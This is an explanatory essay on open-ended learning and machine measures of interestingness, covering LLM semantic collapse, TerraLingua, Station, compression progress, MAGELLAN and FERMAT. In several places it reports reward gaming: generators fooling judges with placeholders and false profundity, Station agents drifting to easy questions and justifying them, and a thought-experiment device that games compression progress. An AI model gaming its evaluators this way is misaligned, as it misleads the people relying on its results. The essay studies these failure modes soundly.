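People's messages were much further apart than the models' messages. Length explains some of the gap, since short comments tend to have less in common than long ones, but a substantial gap remained after adjusting for length. It also remained when people and models started from the same question and wrote the same amount (a difference of 0.140).

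Kong and colleagues call the pattern "semantic collapse", but the name describes only part of it. The main difference seems to be that the models cover a narrow range of meanings from the start and narrow only slightly after that. Their score for the range of meanings in a stretch of text fell by 0.020 over their runs, while the matched human discussions scored 0.313 higher than the models. The Reddit threads were broad from the beginning and stayed that way. On a separate measure, the models moved further from their starting point between the 2nd and the 92nd message than the Reddit threads did (0.175 against 0.058).

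The researchers tried thirteen kinds of intervention. They mixed models from different companies, gave the copies distinct personalities, and inserted random disturbances every 30 rounds. They also prompted the models to treat their memory as a blacklist and to change the topic, setting or format every time. Making the models' word choices more random increased Phi-4's vocabulary 36-fold, but the text became incoherent and its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. None of the interventions reliably widened the range of coherent ideas. But with only three runs per condition and a strict correction for multiple tests, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

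The researchers think the cause may be that a model reads its own earlier text and continues the patterns in it. A single model talking to itself levelled off in the same way, so the effect doesn't require conversation. In Llama 3, they found components that look up earlier sequences and make the model more likely to continue them, and these components grew somewhat stronger as the conversation went on.

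An open-ended learner doesn't have to run as one long conversation. OMNI-EPIC starts each new task from a randomly chosen entry in its archive, which may help explain why its tasks stayed varied over 200 iterations. But Kong and colleagues' models also had an archive of sorts, since they could retrieve old messages, and one prompt included an explicit request for novelty. Neither was enough to keep their output varied when the archive held only the models' own messages.

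### Models that resemble each other

A natural precaution is to have one company's model write the tasks and another's judge them, as OMNI-EPIC does. This helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that language models' answers often lack variety. It examined answers to a wide range of open-ended questions from real users. According to the summary in *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026), it found that each model repeats itself and that different models give similar answers.

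Answers from different providers' models may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. One test asked for original uses for everyday objects such as a shoe, and the other used 100 of the real users' questions. The researchers grouped the models into nine periods by release date and measured the average distance between different providers' answers within each period. That distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the users' questions.

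The trend was downward in all 1,000 resampled versions of the analysis, so its direction did not depend on which models represented each provider. Its meaning is less certain, because Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model and question and did not control for length. Models that have converged on longer, similarly organised lists could look as if they had converged on the same ideas.

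The reward models that Gu and colleagues trained on ratings from Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash agreed far more with each other than with the two human researchers. This suggests that language models make similar judgments, which similar answers alone don't prove. Adding a second language model as a judge may therefore do little to correct the errors that the models share.

The resemblance may not be permanent. Peter and colleagues note that earlier studies most often trace the loss of variety to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Kong and colleagues found the same narrowing in two "uncensored" models, but this doesn't show how a raw model would behave, because people had made those models by fine-tuning them further to refuse less.

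### Notes that outlive their authors

Other experiments give language models more to respond to than each other's words. *TerraLingua* (2026) puts 20 agents, all running the same language model, on a grid where they have to find food. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or after 100 time steps, and it can use energy to produce offspring. Agents can also leave written notes, called artifacts, which others can read, edit, carry or destroy. Runs last up to 3,000 steps, so notes can outlast many generations of agents.

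In the standard version, agents built on each other's notes. Early greetings and offers to cooperate led to plans for sharing food, then to formal rules for sharing energy. In one run, orders to report to a "command hub" provoked manifestos for freedom and then more orders. The longest chain of notes that built on earlier ones averaged 175 links.

The most relevant comparison is with a version in which agents could write notes but not read them. Those populations survived longer (2,251 steps on average against 1,671), but each agent wrote fewer notes. The chains also stayed short, which is unsurprising because agents can't build on notes they can't read.

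The evidence for lasting novelty is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each new note with all earlier ones and rated its novelty from 0 to 5. Most notes scored 0. Only 0.21% scored above 4.2 in the standard version, and 0.12% did when agents couldn't read the notes. This measure favours short runs, because almost anything is new at the start. One note that scored 5 was written at step 0 and read "Hello, I'm alive!" The second version ran longer and produced more notes, which may explain part of the difference between the two percentages.

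The model that rated novelty had no influence on the simulation, and the agents never saw its scores, so they could not learn to exploit them. This separation is worth copying. A system that uses a judge to choose its next task can't keep that judge entirely separate, but it could use a second judge only for evaluation, as Damani and colleagues did.

In another version, the prompt directly encouraged agents to be creative. They wrote 9.6 notes each on average, compared with 5.3 in the standard version, but they neglected looking for food and having offspring, and the populations died out after about 108 steps.

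### Experiments that can fail

Station, the system in which Du and Chung had agents rediscover published findings, adds a stronger check. Its six agents, from three companies, run experiments on real models and publish their results as papers that the others can read and build on. They choose their own topics. Averaged over the three research questions, Station recovered 63% of the findings. With the same experiment time, Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model it used.

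The typical failure in Station is that agents drift towards easy questions and then justify them as important. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys where the light is best, and they added two countermeasures. A supervising agent makes the others propose a direction and stay with it for a fixed time. Every 50 rounds, each agent must also pause to assess its work, often from the point of view of a human researcher in the field.

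On one of the three questions, Du and Chung removed both measures, and the share of findings that Station recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The measures seem to help, but even without them Station was far ahead of the other systems, which recovered at most 19.2% on that question. Most of its advantage must come from something else, perhaps the shared papers or the mix of models, but the study doesn't separate their effects. Station also ran for only 300 rounds and mainly had to rediscover known findings, so its success isn't evidence that it could keep producing novelty indefinitely.

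### Old traps and new ones

In the experiments where a language model only filtered a fixed list, it removed trivial variations without creating a visible new attractor. When a generator can respond to the judge, through training or many rounds of selection, new attractors replace the old ones. These include placeholders, false profundity and patterns that only a model can read.

Escaping these new attractors seems to depend less on having an archive than on what goes into it. Kong and colleagues' models could look up everything they had said, but this didn't help. By contrast, TerraLingua's notes record where agents found food, and Station's papers report experiments that could have failed. Random disturbances from outside can't replace such records, because they carry no information about whether an idea works. DiCode's results in Craftax also fit this pattern, since the language model's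 practice levels were useless until the model received feedback on the agent's performance.

Running experiments protects an agent well against nonsense, because a placeholder can fool a judge but cannot be run as an experiment. It protects much less against easy questions, because an experiment on a minor detail can succeed. The new traps therefore fall into the same two kinds as the old ones. An agent can learn from its own results that garbled ideas lead nowhere, just as it can learn to leave a television that shows static. But the results of a trivial study look like progress, as they did for "collect 3 wood". Station's agents still spent much of their effort on directions that human researchers would consider uninteresting, even though they regularly had to imagine what such a researcher would think.

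## Can interestingness be learned without human judgments?

A learner that could compute interestingness from its own data would not need a judge trained on human writing, which a generator could fool. Learning progress can be computed this way, but trivial variations can score well on it. Jürgen Schmidhuber has long argued for a more ambitious measure, compression progress, which scores the learner's whole experience together instead of task by task.

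### Counting bits

The idea starts from a link between understanding and compression. A learner that has noticed a pattern can store its experience in less space, because it needs to store the pattern only once, plus whatever details the pattern leaves open. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives the reward as

compression progress = C(old program, history) − C(new program, history)

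The history is everything the learner has observed and done so far, the program is what it currently uses to regenerate that history, and C is the number of bits this takes. Both terms cover the same history, including the newest observation, so the reward measures only how much the program improved. Herrmann and Schmidhuber count the length of the learner's model in C. Otherwise a model could appear to compress the data perfectly by containing a copy of it.

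The agent that spends its life rearranging silverware might at first need 200 bits to record each layout, or 20,000 bits for a hundred. It then notices that every layout consists of the same ten pieces in different positions. If stating this rule takes 300 bits and each layout then takes 40, the total falls to 4,300 bits, and the compression progress is 15,700 bits. The 101st layout adds 40 bits to the history, but the agent learns no new rule from it and so gets no reward. Static never brings a reward, because no program shorter than the static itself can describe it.

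In theory, a single formula handles both noise and trivial variation, without anyone having to decide which differences between layouts matter. But it protects a learner from trivial variation only to the extent that the learner can recognize what its tasks have in common.

Schmidhuber claims the principle applies well beyond machine learning. In an early statement of this view, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large compression breakthrough and treats the creativity of artists, musicians and pure mathematicians as a by-product of the same drive for compression progress.

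### Progress has to be predicted

A learner can measure compression progress, like learning progress, only after training. This is a practical drawback for an open-ended system, which has to choose among a vast number of possible tasks and can't train on all of them to find out which were worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that training on everything risks model collapse, in which a model deteriorates from learning on its own output. They therefore want a forward-looking measure, and they point out that in everyday speech people call something interesting when they feel there is more to learn about it.

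They see three difficulties with the obvious approach of training a second model to predict progress. The target keeps moving, since informative material becomes boring once the learner has absorbed it. Training examples are hard to get, because measuring how much a task teaches can take a whole training run. And when a learner improves after studying a large batch of data, it is hard to tell which items caused the improvement. So they ask a more basic question, which is whether the record of past progress alone can help predict future progress.

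To answer it, they use a quantity called time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity:

Kʳ(x) = length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps

The first million binary digits of π show how this works. With very little computing time, the shortest program that outputs them is about a million bits long, because it contains the digits themselves. With more time, a much shorter program can calculate them from a formula. The description length therefore stays flat for a while as r increases, and then drops. Each drop is a compression breakthrough that becomes possible with that amount of computation. An object is interesting, in this sense, if more drops are still to come.

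Whether an object is interesting also depends on what the learner already has. Herrmann and Schmidhuber join the new object to the learner's compressed experience and look at how well the two compress together. An object that is noise adds bits and explains nothing, while one with a pattern of its own gives a local gain. They consider an object most interesting when it leads to a shorter description of things the learner had already seen.

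### The longer the wait, the smaller the chance

The main result concerns how long a learner should persist when nothing has improved for a while. A description has two parts, a model and the details that the model leaves open. Normally, one extra bit of model saves one bit of detail, so the total doesn't change. This is what happens when a neural network merely memorises its data. A drop occurs when the extra bits of model save more than they cost. The stagnation length is the number of bits the model has grown since the last drop, and

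chance of a further drop ≈ 2^−(stagnation length)

This gives odds of about one in a thousand after 10 bits without a drop, and about one in a billion after 30. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter, whereas OMNI's curriculum ranks tasks by the size of the recent change.

The formula holds only up to a factor that can grow like a power of the data's length. For a million bits of data, that factor could be a million or more, so the formula is of little use for short waits. It becomes informative once the stagnation length is much greater than the logarithm of the data's length, which is about 20 for a million bits.

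The theory also uses the Busy Beaver function to convert model size into computing time. This function gives the largest number of steps a program of a given length can run before halting. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, and most of the running times it gives are physically impossible. The chance therefore halves with each additional bit of model, which is very different from halving with each additional hour of training.

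### What kind of world is it?

The forecast also depends on a prior, an assumption about which data the learner is likely to encounter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three. Under the Length Prior, random typing generates the data, so short strings are more likely than long ones. Under the Algorithmic Prior, random typing generates a program and the data are its output, so data that a short program can produce are more likely. The Speed Prior also takes running time into account, favouring data that a short program can produce quickly.

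The table applies their formulas to a learner whose description is now 1,000 bits long and whose model has reached 200 bits.

| Prior | Chance of a further drop | Expected description length after a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Length | very small | 998 bits |
| Algorithmic | about 800 times as high | 600 bits |
| Speed | practically zero | 600 bits |

A learner that makes a further discovery can expect to save only about 2 bits under the Length Prior, but 400 under the Algorithmic Prior. The odds of making a discovery are also better under the Algorithmic Prior, so the expected progress is about 160,000 times greater. Expected progress is lowest under the Speed Prior because, if a shorter description existed, a fast program would probably have produced it already.

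A learner facing something new therefore can't predict its progress from its own record alone. It also needs a view of what kind of world it is in. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think a mature system would learn this from experience, finding for instance that progress on noisy data stops early while progress on mathematical proofs continues. This doesn't require a human judge, but the content of a task does matter after all, and a system built today would probably get its first ideas about content from a model trained on human text.

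### Billions of tiny programs

Since the theory deals in impossible running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber checked whether the pattern survives at realistic ones. They used three very simple systems that can, in principle, compute anything a computer can:

- In a 2-tag system, the computer reads the first symbol of a string, deletes the first two, and adds to the end whatever the rules prescribe for the symbol it read. They ran about 120 million sets of rules.
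- Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1, according to the cell and its two neighbours. They ran about 34 million starting rows.
- Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven. They ran every program of up to 11 instructions, about 2.3 billion in all.

Each program ran for at most 100,000 steps. Many outputs came from several programs, some short but slow and others long but fast, so the researchers could trace how the shortest description of each output got shorter as the time limit rose. They then measured how much more compression followed, on average, after a given number of steps without progress.

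In all three systems, the remaining progress shrank towards zero as the wait grew, and prospects were best under the Algorithmic Prior. The main departure from the theory was that prospects under the Speed Prior were better than predicted. This was clearest for Rule 110, where programs need some start-up time and none are very fast.

These results are good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on impossible running times. They are weaker evidence about the data a learner would meet, because every object tested was the output of a tiny program. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that weather, living organisms and Conway's Game of Life behave differently, because they seem to offer new regularities at every scale. A long history of discoveries in such objects should then be a better sign than one recent drop. The researchers don't yet have a prior that favours these objects.

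These tests also involved no learner. The researchers found the shortest descriptions by running every program, which is infeasible for anything longer. A neural network follows a single path through the possible descriptions and may miss the best ones, though the researchers assume that a good system stays close to them. They also have no way to compare different kinds of effort, such as more training, a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning. For now, they can offer builders a rule of thumb, which is to track how recently each task produced substantial progress.

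### An agent that predicts its own progress

Predicting learning progress is easier than predicting compression, and Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to do a version of it in *MAGELLAN*. The agent is a small language model that learns by reinforcement in a text game called Little-Zoo. It can pick up objects, grow plants with water, raise herbivores with plants, and raise carnivores with herbivores. Each goal pairs an instruction with a starting scene. Of the 25,000 goals in the main test, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something essential. About 4,000 were to pick something up, and only about 25 were to raise a carnivore.

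The method of Kanitscheider and colleagues would test the agent on every goal at regular intervals, which is too expensive for a list this long. A cheaper method updates a goal's record only when the agent practises that goal, but then it misses any improvement that carries over from one goal to another. Gaven and colleagues instead trained a second copy of the language model to read a goal and predict the agent's chance of success. They also kept older versions of this predictor, and the estimate is

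estimated learning progress = | success predicted now − success predicted by an older version |

The predictor works from the text of the goal, so a result on one goal also changes its estimates for similar ones. Once the agent has learned to pick up a few objects, predicted success rises for thousands of similar goals together and then levels off, even for goals the agent has never tried. The curriculum should therefore be less likely to work through these trivial variations one by one.

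Over 500,000 episodes, this was the only method without expert help that reached a success rate of at least 90% on all four kinds of goal. Agents that practised goals at random, or with a separate record for each goal, never mastered all four kinds. On goals it hadn't seen in training, the predictor's estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method with separate records, which had to predict failure on any new goal.

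A curriculum in which researchers had sorted the goals into groups beforehand had an error of 0.09 and learned faster. One of its groups contained all the impossible goals, so it could dismiss them together. The two methods also differed when Gaven and colleagues replaced every goal partway through training. If the agent was getting better at raising carnivores at that point, the predictor identified the new carnivore goals and the agent carried on. If the agent had stopped improving at everything, the predictor had no recent progress to extrapolate from, and the curriculum with the researchers' groups found the next useful goals sooner.

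The predictor began as a language model trained on human text, but that text seems to explain only a small part of how it came to group similar goals. Before further training, its internal representation of the goals had no discernible grouping, and a version with the language model frozen did poorly. Most of the useful grouping must have come from the agent's own successes and failures.

However, people wrote the instructions and the rules of the zoo. Nothing in Little-Zoo happens by chance, so the experiment doesn't test whether the predictor resists noise. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to open-ended learning in the real world. The predictor also doesn't measure whether raising a lion is more worthwhile than picking up a chair, and the agent got to the lions because it still had something to learn there.

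### Discoveries made to order

Even a perfect forecast of compression progress would be a poor guide if that progress isn't always worth having. Schmidhuber gave a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, whose title, as Discover lists it, called compression progress the principle behind "Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was in the audience and described the exchange in a 2016 MIRI talk, *AI Alignment*. By his account, Schmidhuber proposed increasing compression as the only goal an advanced AI would need, since both science and art serve it. Yudkowsky replied that a device that encrypts a stream of data and then reveals the key would serve that goal far better than science or art.

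Such a device might pick a secret 256-bit key and use it to encrypt a million 1s. The output looks like static, so the agent has to store about a million bits. Then the device displays the key. The agent can now describe the same output as "a million 1s, encrypted with this key", which takes perhaps a few thousand bits, so it earns nearly a million bits of compression progress. The device then picks a new key and starts again. The agent keeps earning this reward even if it knows how the device works, because it can't guess the next key. Its total reward grows for as long as the device runs, but it learns nothing useful.

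The device is a degenerate attractor designed for the measure that was supposed to have none. Unlike ordinary static, its static always becomes compressible. Predicting progress in advance doesn't help either. Herrmann and Schmidhuber rate an object most interesting when it leads to a shorter description of past experience, as the key does. Because the device produced progress recently, their rule of thumb would correctly predict more and send the agent back to it.

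Steve Rayhawk raised much the same objection in 2009, and Looks worked out when it applies. In Rayhawk's version, a random seed of n bits determines a far longer sequence that looks random, and the agent later gets to see the seed. Whether this counts as progress depends on how the agent charges for computing time:

- If time is free, there is no progress. The agent could have described the sequence all along with a short program that tries every possible seed until one fits, so learning the seed saves nothing.
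- If the cost grows only with the logarithm of time, as in the Speed Prior, the seed saves about log n bits. That is 8 bits for a seed of 256.
- If the agent is simply unable to try every seed, it gains almost the full length of the sequence.

Every real agent is in the last position, since none can try 2^256 seeds. Compression progress was meant for agents with limited computing power. An agent with unlimited power would find every pattern at once and have no progress left to make.

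If the agent were rewarded only for patterns it worked out itself, the key would bring it no reward, but its best strategy would then be to build codes just weak enough to break. It is hard to exclude such codes without also excluding much of mathematics, where people set themselves puzzles and solve them.

The objection concerns the highest possible score, which a weak learner may never get near. Most of the curious agents described earlier compress their experience with small neural networks that couldn't use a cryptographic key, so to them the device would be just another noisy television. An agent that can write and run code could use the key, so the objection still applies to it. The device is only a thought experiment, but so was the noisy television until Burda and colleagues built one.

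Yudkowsky's account includes no reply from Schmidhuber. Looks thanks Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussions but doesn't report Schmidhuber's view. The main text of the 2026 paper by Herrmann and Schmidhuber discusses noise but not manufactured secrets.

Looks proposes weighting the data, so that compressing a pseudorandom sequence would count for nothing, while compressing the knowledge in books or pictures of human faces would count for something. Looks admits that this is less elegant, but thinks it is closer to how human curiosity works, since people care about faces and relationships before they find any patterns in them. The weights would have to come from somewhere, and Looks's examples of books and faces come from what people care about. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) reached a similar conclusion about the goals of advanced AI in general, recommending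 that such a system learn human values in detail and inherit them.

### Evolving a measure of mathematical interest

A program can search for a good measure of interestingness, so that nobody has to choose weights by hand. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics. Its environment, FERMAT, starts from a few definitions and builds new ones with nine fixed rules. One rule, for example, turns multiplication into divisibility by defining x to divide y if x × z = y for some z. Four more rules produce conjectures, which an automated prover tries to prove or disprove. The number of possible definitions becomes enormous within a few steps, so the system needs a score to decide which concepts to build on.

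HR, a program from 2000, used scores that its designers had written by hand. One favours concepts that take few steps to construct, which the designers called comprehensibility. Another, novelty, looks at how many other concepts have the same examples. The new method, EvoAbstract, evolves the score instead:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best scoring programs so far and writes new ones.
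2. Each new program guides FERMAT through several runs, and its fitness is the average reward it collects.
3. Every eight rounds, the language model looks for useful pieces of code in the best programs and adds them to a library from which later programs can borrow.

Without the third step, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier technique for evolving programs. The table shows the average reward in a 60-second run from each of three starting points. The first has only zero, the successor function (which adds one) and equality. The second also has basic arithmetic, and the third is a finite field, a number system with 27 elements.

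| What scores the concepts | Zero and successor | Arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Novelty did about as well as choosing at random. Comprehensibility was the best of the handwritten scores, and EvoAbstract beat it by 17% from the barest starting point, by 83% in the finite field and by a factor of 2.8 in arithmetic. The library of borrowed code made no clear difference, since EvoAbstract was ahead of FunSearch in only one column, and by much less than its own variation between runs. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the library speeds up the search early on but later makes the new programs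 too similar.

GPT-4o did little better than chance on average when asked to write a formula for interestingness, and even its best attempt was far behind the evolved programs in two of the three columns. Feedback on which formulas worked improved the results. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and a current one might write better formulas on the first attempt.

The evolved scores are ordinary, readable code and contain no reference to mathematicians or famous theorems. They reward properties such as a good balance between examples and counterexamples, or a varied history of construction steps. Using these scores, FERMAT got from zero and successor to addition, multiplication and divisibility, and from arithmetic to powers and prime numbers.

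The human judgment comes in through the reward. FERMAT gives the system one point for each item it produces from a prepared list, and nothing for anything else. For number theory, Tsoukalas and colleagues took 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, and they compiled a similar list of 67 for the finite field. EvoAbstract therefore searches for the formula that best helps the system rediscover what people already consider worth teaching. A fruitful definition that no textbook contains scores zero, the same as a pointless one. Even by this measure the system falls well short, since 24 points is about 13% of the number theory list and it found few of the listed conjectures.

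The best evolved measures overrated the concept of equality, which is useful at the start, and the system went on to produce many redundant or empty statements about it. These statements earned no credit under the list of human concepts, but using the list did not prevent them.

A formula that uses only the structure of a theory could in principle keep working after the list runs out. Tsoukalas and colleagues scored each formula on the same list that had guided its evolution, so their results don't show whether it would. One could test this by evolving a measure on number theory and checking whether it picks out the important concepts in another field, much as Gangloff applied weights from one theorem library to another. To remove people from the reward as well, one could reward definitions that shorten the proofs of many theorems, which would be a form of compression progress. But a system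 that also chooses the theorems could fill its theory with statements whose proofs its definitions happen to shorten, which would put it in the same position as the agent with the encryption device.

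## Does the repair only import human judgments of what is worth doing?

FERMAT evolved its own formula for interestingness, but it earned points only for rediscovering what people had already put in a textbook. One can suspect OMNI and its successors of something similar. Perhaps the language model has no insight into what is worth learning and merely passes on what people have already decided. Set out as an argument, the charge is:

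1. A learner guided only by novelty or learning progress can go on practising trivial variations forever.
2. To leave them behind, it needs a standard for which differences between tasks matter.
3. Neither novelty nor learning progress contains that standard.
4. OMNI and its successors take the standard from a foundation model, which learned it from human data.
5. Therefore, the repair works only by importing human judgments of what is worth doing.

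Premise 3 is the most open to doubt, because the agent that Gaven and colleagues trained in Little-Zoo learned which goals are similar mostly from its own practice. But similarity is only part of the standard, and that agent did not assess which goals were worthwhile.

The larger difficulty is that the conclusion is ambiguous. It may mean that the judgments come from human data. It may mean that they favour things only humans have reason to favour, so that another intelligent learner would do better with different judgments. Or it may mean that the judgments are right only because humans make them.

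One of these claims can be true while another is false. A child learns from a teacher that 7 × 8 = 56 and that a knight in chess moves in an L shape. Both beliefs have a human origin, but only the chess rule depends on people having agreed to it. The five steps above establish the claim about origin but not the other two.

### A deliberate import

Zhang and colleagues accept that OMNI's judgments of what is interesting come from humans, and they present this as its strength. They adapt Newton's remark about the shoulders of giants, writing that modern AI sees further by standing on "giant human datasets". They also cite Potter Stewart, a US Supreme Court judge who wrote "I know it when I see it" instead of giving a definition. In their view, people recognise interesting tasks in the same way, so a model trained on what people write should identify them better than a formula.

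Zhang and colleagues trust people because people can sense that an idea has potential before they know where it leads. They credit this sense with the wheel, farming, vaccines and rock and roll. This track record is flattering because it includes only successes. People also found alchemy and perpetual motion fascinating for centuries.

The appeal to a track record also counts against the claim about authority. If human taste deserves trust because it led to farming and vaccines, then a machine with better results would deserve more trust. Rock and roll is a harder case, because it is difficult to say what makes it worthwhile apart from people's enjoyment of it.

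### What would a human want to learn next?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber grant that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. They think its language model in effect predicts what a human would want to learn next, and that this is the wrong guide for a machine, which learns differently and starts from different knowledge.

Suppose a neural network can add numbers of up to five digits. A person who can do that has almost nothing to learn from adding six-digit numbers, so a model of interestingness would probably label that task boring. But the network may have learned methods that work only for short numbers, and practice on longer ones may force it to learn the general procedure.

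They also object that a language model can rate a text or a task by the standards it found in its training data, but can't look inside itself to see what it could still learn or where more effort would lead to a breakthrough. In OMNI, the judge and the learner are separate systems, so even perfect knowledge of itself would not have given GPT-3 information about what the learner could still learn.

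Their last objection is that there is no reason to expect a language model to tell a promising direction from a dead end in fields where people have not yet developed intuitions. Gangloff's judge ranked results fairly well in papers that appeared after its release, but human mathematicians had written those papers in established fields. An open-ended learner might eventually work on problems that no person has thought about.

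All three objections concern the content of human data, which would do no harm if humans and machines had the same things left to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want the cycle of learning and generating new tasks to run without human filtering, handmade curricula or data created by researchers. No individual scientist meets that standard, because scientists acquire much of their taste from teachers. But humanity as a whole had no such teacher, so an imported taste might still be acceptable as a starting point if the machine could outgrow it.

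### Does the machine contribute anything of its own?

One reply is that OMNI still measures learning progress from the agent's own record, and its language model only adjusts the resulting weights. This partly answers the criticism, because it protects the agent from tasks that would teach a human something but teach the agent nothing. It doesn't help with tasks that would teach the agent a lot but look dull to people, such as adding six-digit numbers. OMNI would measure high progress on that task and then cut its weight to a thousandth of its value.

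Zhang and colleagues also suggest handing more of the decision to the foundation model. They imagine an agent that has learned to handle delicate objects and now tries to peel an egg. It fails for a long time, so its measured progress is zero and the task looks too hard. A model that knew the agent's history might conclude that the agent needs more attempts. Their preliminary results suggest that models can make such assessments. This would fix a weakness, because a success rate stuck at zero doesn't distinguish an impossible task from one the agent has nearly learned. But such a system would give up its only independent measurement, as OMNI-EPIC largely did.

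A growing archive changes what the judge counts as already known, but not its standard for which differences matter. After a thousand discoveries that no human has made, the judge compares each new task with those discoveries, so its verdicts no longer repeat anything people wrote. It still applies the standard it learned from human data unless someone retrains it on which tasks turned out to be useful, and no experiment with OMNI did that.

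A machine can go against human taste and be right when there is another way to measure success. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) discusses AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo won games with moves that professionals would have considered very unlikely, and people have since improved their own play by studying it. If a panel of professionals had needed to approve each new style of play as interesting, the panel might have rejected some of AlphaGo's best ideas. AlphaGo could learn without such a panel only because Go has a rule for who wins. People invented that rule, and an open-ended learner has no single rule like it.

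### Noise is boring to everyone, trivia only to some

Hughes and colleagues also offer a definition of open-endedness that helps with the claim about content. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one artifact after another and tries to predict the later ones. Let error(t, T) be the observer's expected error about artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

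- novelty: for every T after t, some later artifact T′ has error(t, T′) > error(t, T)
- learnability: error(t′, T) < error(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

In other words, anyone who stops learning keeps being surprised, and more experience always helps with prediction. The paper's example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in them, but an engineering student finds them both new and instructive.

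Random noise does not stay interesting for any observer. Someone who watches static eventually learns the odds, after which the expected error stops growing. If a remote control keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, the surprises continue, but earlier channels don't help predict later ones. Avoiding noise is therefore not a human preference that a language model has to supply. This fits the success of Hou and colleagues' agent, which didn't use a language model.

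Trivial variation, by contrast, can meet both conditions forever, depending on the observer. Suppose the artifacts are the tasks "collect 1 wood", "collect 2 wood" and so on, and a simple observer always guesses the last number it saw. Its error is the squared difference. After three tasks, its error is 49 for the tenth task and 289 for the twentieth, so novelty keeps growing. After eight tasks, its error for the tenth has fallen to 4, so experience helps. But an observer that works out the rule "add one" makes no errors after that, and one that looks only at the kind of activity never sees anything new.

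Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the observer's measure of error contains the notion of interestingness. The interesting parts of an artifact are those the observer has decided are useful to learn about. Their definition therefore shows exactly where the problem lies but doesn't solve it, because somebody still has to choose the observer. They give priority to human observers because the purpose of AI research is to make things of value to people. This is a practical version of the claim about authority. Human judgments count because humans are the intended beneficiaries, whether or not those judgments are correct in some deeper sense.

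### Might different minds come to agree?

Human taste could track something general even though it comes from humans. Gangloff gives a reason to think so in mathematics. A machine can list true statements derived from the axioms, but researchers who considered this in the 1950s found that it produces almost nothing anyone would call mathematics. Mathematicians keep a small framework of concepts and results from which they can rebuild the rest. An AI might build this framework much faster, but its time is limited too, so it would also have to choose what to keep. The argument rests on limited time, which all real learners share, and not on human psychology.

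However, it doesn't single out one standard. Gangloff contrasts G. H. Hardy, who valued mathematics for having no use, with the physicist Eugene Wigner, who marvelled at how useful it is. An engineer's framework and a pure mathematician's would only partly overlap, and a machine might need a third.

In games, the general regularity could be usefulness for later tasks. Under Crafter's rules, making a pickaxe opens up several further skills, while collecting a ninth piece of wood opens up none. OMNI's agent improved even on the numerical repeats, which fits this explanation.

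Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention that general intelligences, human or artificial, may eventually share one conception of interestingness. If so, the claim about content is false in the long run, and human data lets machines start closer to that conception. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber don't think anyone can assume that today's language models are close to it. A judge has to choose tasks now, and if its conception is far from the shared one, it may steer the learner away from the experiences that would have led to convergence.

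Agreement between people and models doesn't show whether the repair only imports human judgments, because the models learned from people's writing. Gangloff calls agreement within a single culture evidence of intersubjectivity only, since it may reflect something about the theorems or only what mathematicians have learned to value together. To separate the two, Gangloff widens the group of evaluators step by step, because a shared culture can't explain agreement among people who don't share it. Agreement counts as more objective the further it extends. Full objectivity can't be reached for now, since every group available for testing consists of humans doing mathematics today.

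A language model doesn't widen this group much. A better test would use learners of several designs that had never seen human text, and measure how much practice on one task improves their performance on others. If practice on tasks people call trivial also did little to improve these learners' performance on other tasks, that would be evidence against the claim about content. If people's labels predicted the improvement only for learners trained on human data, the claim would look much stronger.

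Even in this test, a person would have to choose the tasks on which to measure the improvement. If all conceivable tasks counted equally, practice at collecting wood would look extremely valuable, since it helps with "collect N wood" for every N. The experimenters would have to decide that a million versions of one task don't count a million times. They could try to justify this by the structure of the tasks, but they would eventually have to decide which achievements matter. The claim about authority is therefore harder to refute by experiment than the claim about content.

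### Curiosity as a value that needs no humans

Some people hope that curiosity could guide an advanced AI without anyone having to teach it human values. The best-known defender of this idea is Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. In remarks quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, he proposed making AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that such an AI would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", in the same way that Earth is much more interesting than Mars.

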